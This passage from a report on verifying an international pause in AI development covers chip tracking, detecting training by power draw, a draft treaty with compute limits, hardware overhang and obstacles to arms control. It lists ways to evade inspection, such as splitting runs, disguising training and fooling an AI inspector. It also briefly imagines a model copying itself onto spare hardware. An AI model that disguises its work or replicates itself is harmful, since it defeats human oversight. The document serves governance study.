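| Size of training runs | Inspection of code and records, repeat runs of sampled work | Inspectors could start now, but automated checks are immature | Divide a run among sites or leave part of it undeclared |
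| Research or customer use | Power measurements, counters built into chips | Laboratory tests | Disguise training as customer service |
| Research activity | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Familiar from other fields, but untried for an AI agreement | Use a small, secret team |

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates advanced packaging, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch firm makes the most advanced lithography machines. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to small and unknown owners.

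Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed agreements and conclude that if the permitted amount of compute fell, the search for hidden chips would fail first. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but smaller sites look much like ordinary buildings. But if inspectors could track every new chip, they would have to find the hidden ones only once, at the start.

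Evidence on whether AI training can be told apart from other computing work improved during 2026. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested whether methods for detecting training survive deliberate evasion. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reported such tests in June, using physical counters that chips already have. In September, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200. Its detector distinguished training, running a finished model, and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it. Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, testing each one on a detector prepared only for the other three. The detector still caught at least 99 percent of training in three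 of the four cases.

A 3 percent error rate is impressive for one chip, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips it would mean about 3,000 wrong readings at any moment. A large training run should still stand out because thousands of chips work in step.

A bigger difficulty is that developers run trained models for research as well as for customers. When an AI agent designs experiments, its chips do the same kind of computing as chips that answer customers' questions. Even a perfect detector of training would therefore miss much of the research that AI now does for its developers.

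Inspectors could learn more from the data going into and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of how a cluster is used, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. Someone would still have to use that evidence to judge whether the owner had described the work truthfully and whether the agreement allowed it.

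Research itself leaves the fewest physical traces, so checking it would depend on people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers who should do the checking, since countries won't trust one another to enforce the rules at home. Interviews and whistleblowers work best when a secret project needs many staff, but a project that relied on AI agents could be run with very few people knowing about it.

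### A draft agreement with hard limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty written by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

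| Compute used for a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations, to train an existing model further | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Less than 10²² operations | No approval needed |

These limits are low. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times the banned amount. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

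The agreement would also require each country to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites that inspectors can visit, within 120 days. Each country would have to update its list of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The smallest site that satellites reliably find is about 600 times larger than a 16-chip cluster, so the coalition would depend on sales records, interviews and police work. Scher and colleagues expect that finding sites with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and think that anything below 100 could be quite difficult.

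The limit of 16 H100s is based on how quickly an undeclared cluster of that size could compute. At a realistic but optimistic efficiency, it would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so it would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days but need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴.

By late 2026, letting people keep using existing models had become the draft's weak point. Scher and colleagues wrote that countries had to stop before AI could substantially automate its own development, or they would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. A pause on the draft's terms today would still let companies run the models that already do a growing share of their research.

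### Why a fixed limit has to fall

A limit on compute restricts capability less as algorithms become more efficient. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites a broader measure that may be improving at least tenfold a year. The table shows how much compute a developer would need in later years to match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, and how long that training would take on 16 H100s.

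| Years from now | Compute, threefold gains | Time on 16 H100s | Compute, tenfold gains | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 10²³ | 73 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 10²² | 7 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 10²¹ | 18 hours |

To keep the forbidden run as slow as it is now, the coalition would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to fewer than two after two years of threefold annual gains, and to less than one chip after three years. Long before then, it would have to search for clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard.

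*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes letting an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. In the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need the consent of both the United States and China.

This is why Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes training more efficient, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the trend, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The trend might slow even without this ban. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gains they could reconstruct came from changes that help more at larger scale, so a cap on the size of training runs would itself remove some of the benefit. The limit may therefore fall more slowly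 than in the table, but this effect doesn't protect against an invention that works well on small clusters.

### Building the tools before agreeing on limits

The Institute for Progress takes nearly the opposite approach in its 2026 report, which doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres, whereas better tools would let them restrict only the most dangerous work. Without such tools, it warns, "pacing" could in practice mean pausing.

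It describes four kinds of tool:

1. Meters outside the chips record power use and similar signals, from which inspectors infer the type of work.
2. Secure mechanisms inside the chips confirm facts about what the chips are running.
3. Spot checks rerun a small sample of the work to see whether the results match what the owner declared.
4. A trusted AI system inspects confidential records, reports only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then erases its memory.

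None of these is mature. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification.

The institute's main recommendation is a consortium of government and industry, led jointly by CAISI. The consortium would ask AI and cloud companies to contribute hardware for testing, since a single rack can cost over $3 million, and would coordinate the construction of a data centre designed from the start for verification. It would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for proving that another team has cheated. The contest seems the most useful of the proposals, because the largest gap in the evidence is how the tools perform against a determined opponent. The institute also recommends that DARPA and the National Science Foundation, two government agencies that fund research, set up verification programmes,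 that the Commerce Department keep a register of chips, that intelligence agencies look for undeclared data centres abroad, and that American officials discuss verification methods with China.

Cheaper monitoring extends the agreement in Gan's model, so the investment could pay off even if nobody knows yet what the agreement will say. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing chip mechanisms that could withstand a hostile state would take two to five years, plus more time to install them. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, in about 15 months. An agreement before then would need human inspectors in the buildings, much as the draft treaty proposes, and the institute expects intelligence agencies to do a large part of the work.

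### Chips that pile up during a pause

Growing compute creates a danger even if nobody cheats. If compute doubles every six months, there would be 64 times as many chips after a three-year pause, and by Gan's square-root rule, research would resume at eight times its earlier speed. At Epoch's slower growth rate, there would be about 16 times as many chips, and research would be four times as fast. This unused potential is called a hardware overhang.

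Some people have used the growing supply of computing power as an argument for going faster now. They reasoned that if the best models always need most of the world's chips, capability can grow only gradually. Sam Altman made this case in 2023, according to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model using most of the world's chips might find ways to run thousands of copies of itself on the same hardware, so racing wouldn't prevent a sudden jump. They add that Altman undercut his own argument by rushing to build far more computing hardware.

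The reply addresses racing, but it doesn't remove the overhang at the end of a pause. The pause helps only if safety research gains more from it than the faster restart takes away. In Gan's simulation, a two-year pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent, despite the faster restart. But this assumes that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If both keep going until they finish, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 79 percent.

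Countries could also stop adding chips, which would keep the response window from shrinking further. Scher and colleagues consider dismantling existing chips too, after which a country that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and relied on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. Gan's results suggest that the drawbacks of this choice grow every year.

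### Five obstacles to AI arms control

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also explained why that would be hard to arrange. Goldstein (2026), writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, draws four obstacles from that piece and adds a fifth.

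Time is short, and earlier arms control agreements took decades to build the necessary trust and equipment. A company can hide a training run more easily than an army can hide a missile silo. Verification has to cover every serious developer in the world, and chip designers and manufacturers have to take part. Goldstein thinks China is unlikely to agree, because it wants to erase the American lead.

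The small number of chip makers is the least discouraging point, because their cooperation would make tracking practical. Inspectors may be unable to see a training run, but they can see the data centre needed for a very large one, so knowing where the chips are gives them somewhere to begin. This method becomes less effective as efficiency improves. For worldwide coverage, Scher and colleagues rely on the United States and China to bring in other countries through trade, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a project.

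The problems of time and China have no comparable answer. The Institute for Progress notes that American and Chinese companies signed the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, and that the Trump administration's dialogue with China on AI risk in September 2026 offered a chance to discuss verification. Both fall far short of allowing foreign inspectors into a data centre.

### Whether inspectors would learn too much

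Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a developer that wanted to do a medium-sized training run would have to show inspectors all its code and data. This access would be supervised and logged, and inspectors would not be allowed to take data or storage devices away. They would still remember what they had read, and the draft lists leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's drawbacks.

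Reading power meters reveals much less than reading code, and an AI inspector with no memory could in principle read everything while disclosing almost nothing. But the Institute for Progress warns that the inspected party could prepare material to trick such an inspector, and that some verification equipment might give spies a new means of access. A country would therefore have to choose between inspectors who learn too much and instruments it can't yet rely on.

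Leaks would also affect how long the agreement could last. In Gan's model, the follower gets most of its early progress from the leader's discoveries, and halving the rate at which those discoveries spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Inspections that spread discoveries faster would shorten the catch-up time, leaving the leader less time to act on the inspectors' findings.
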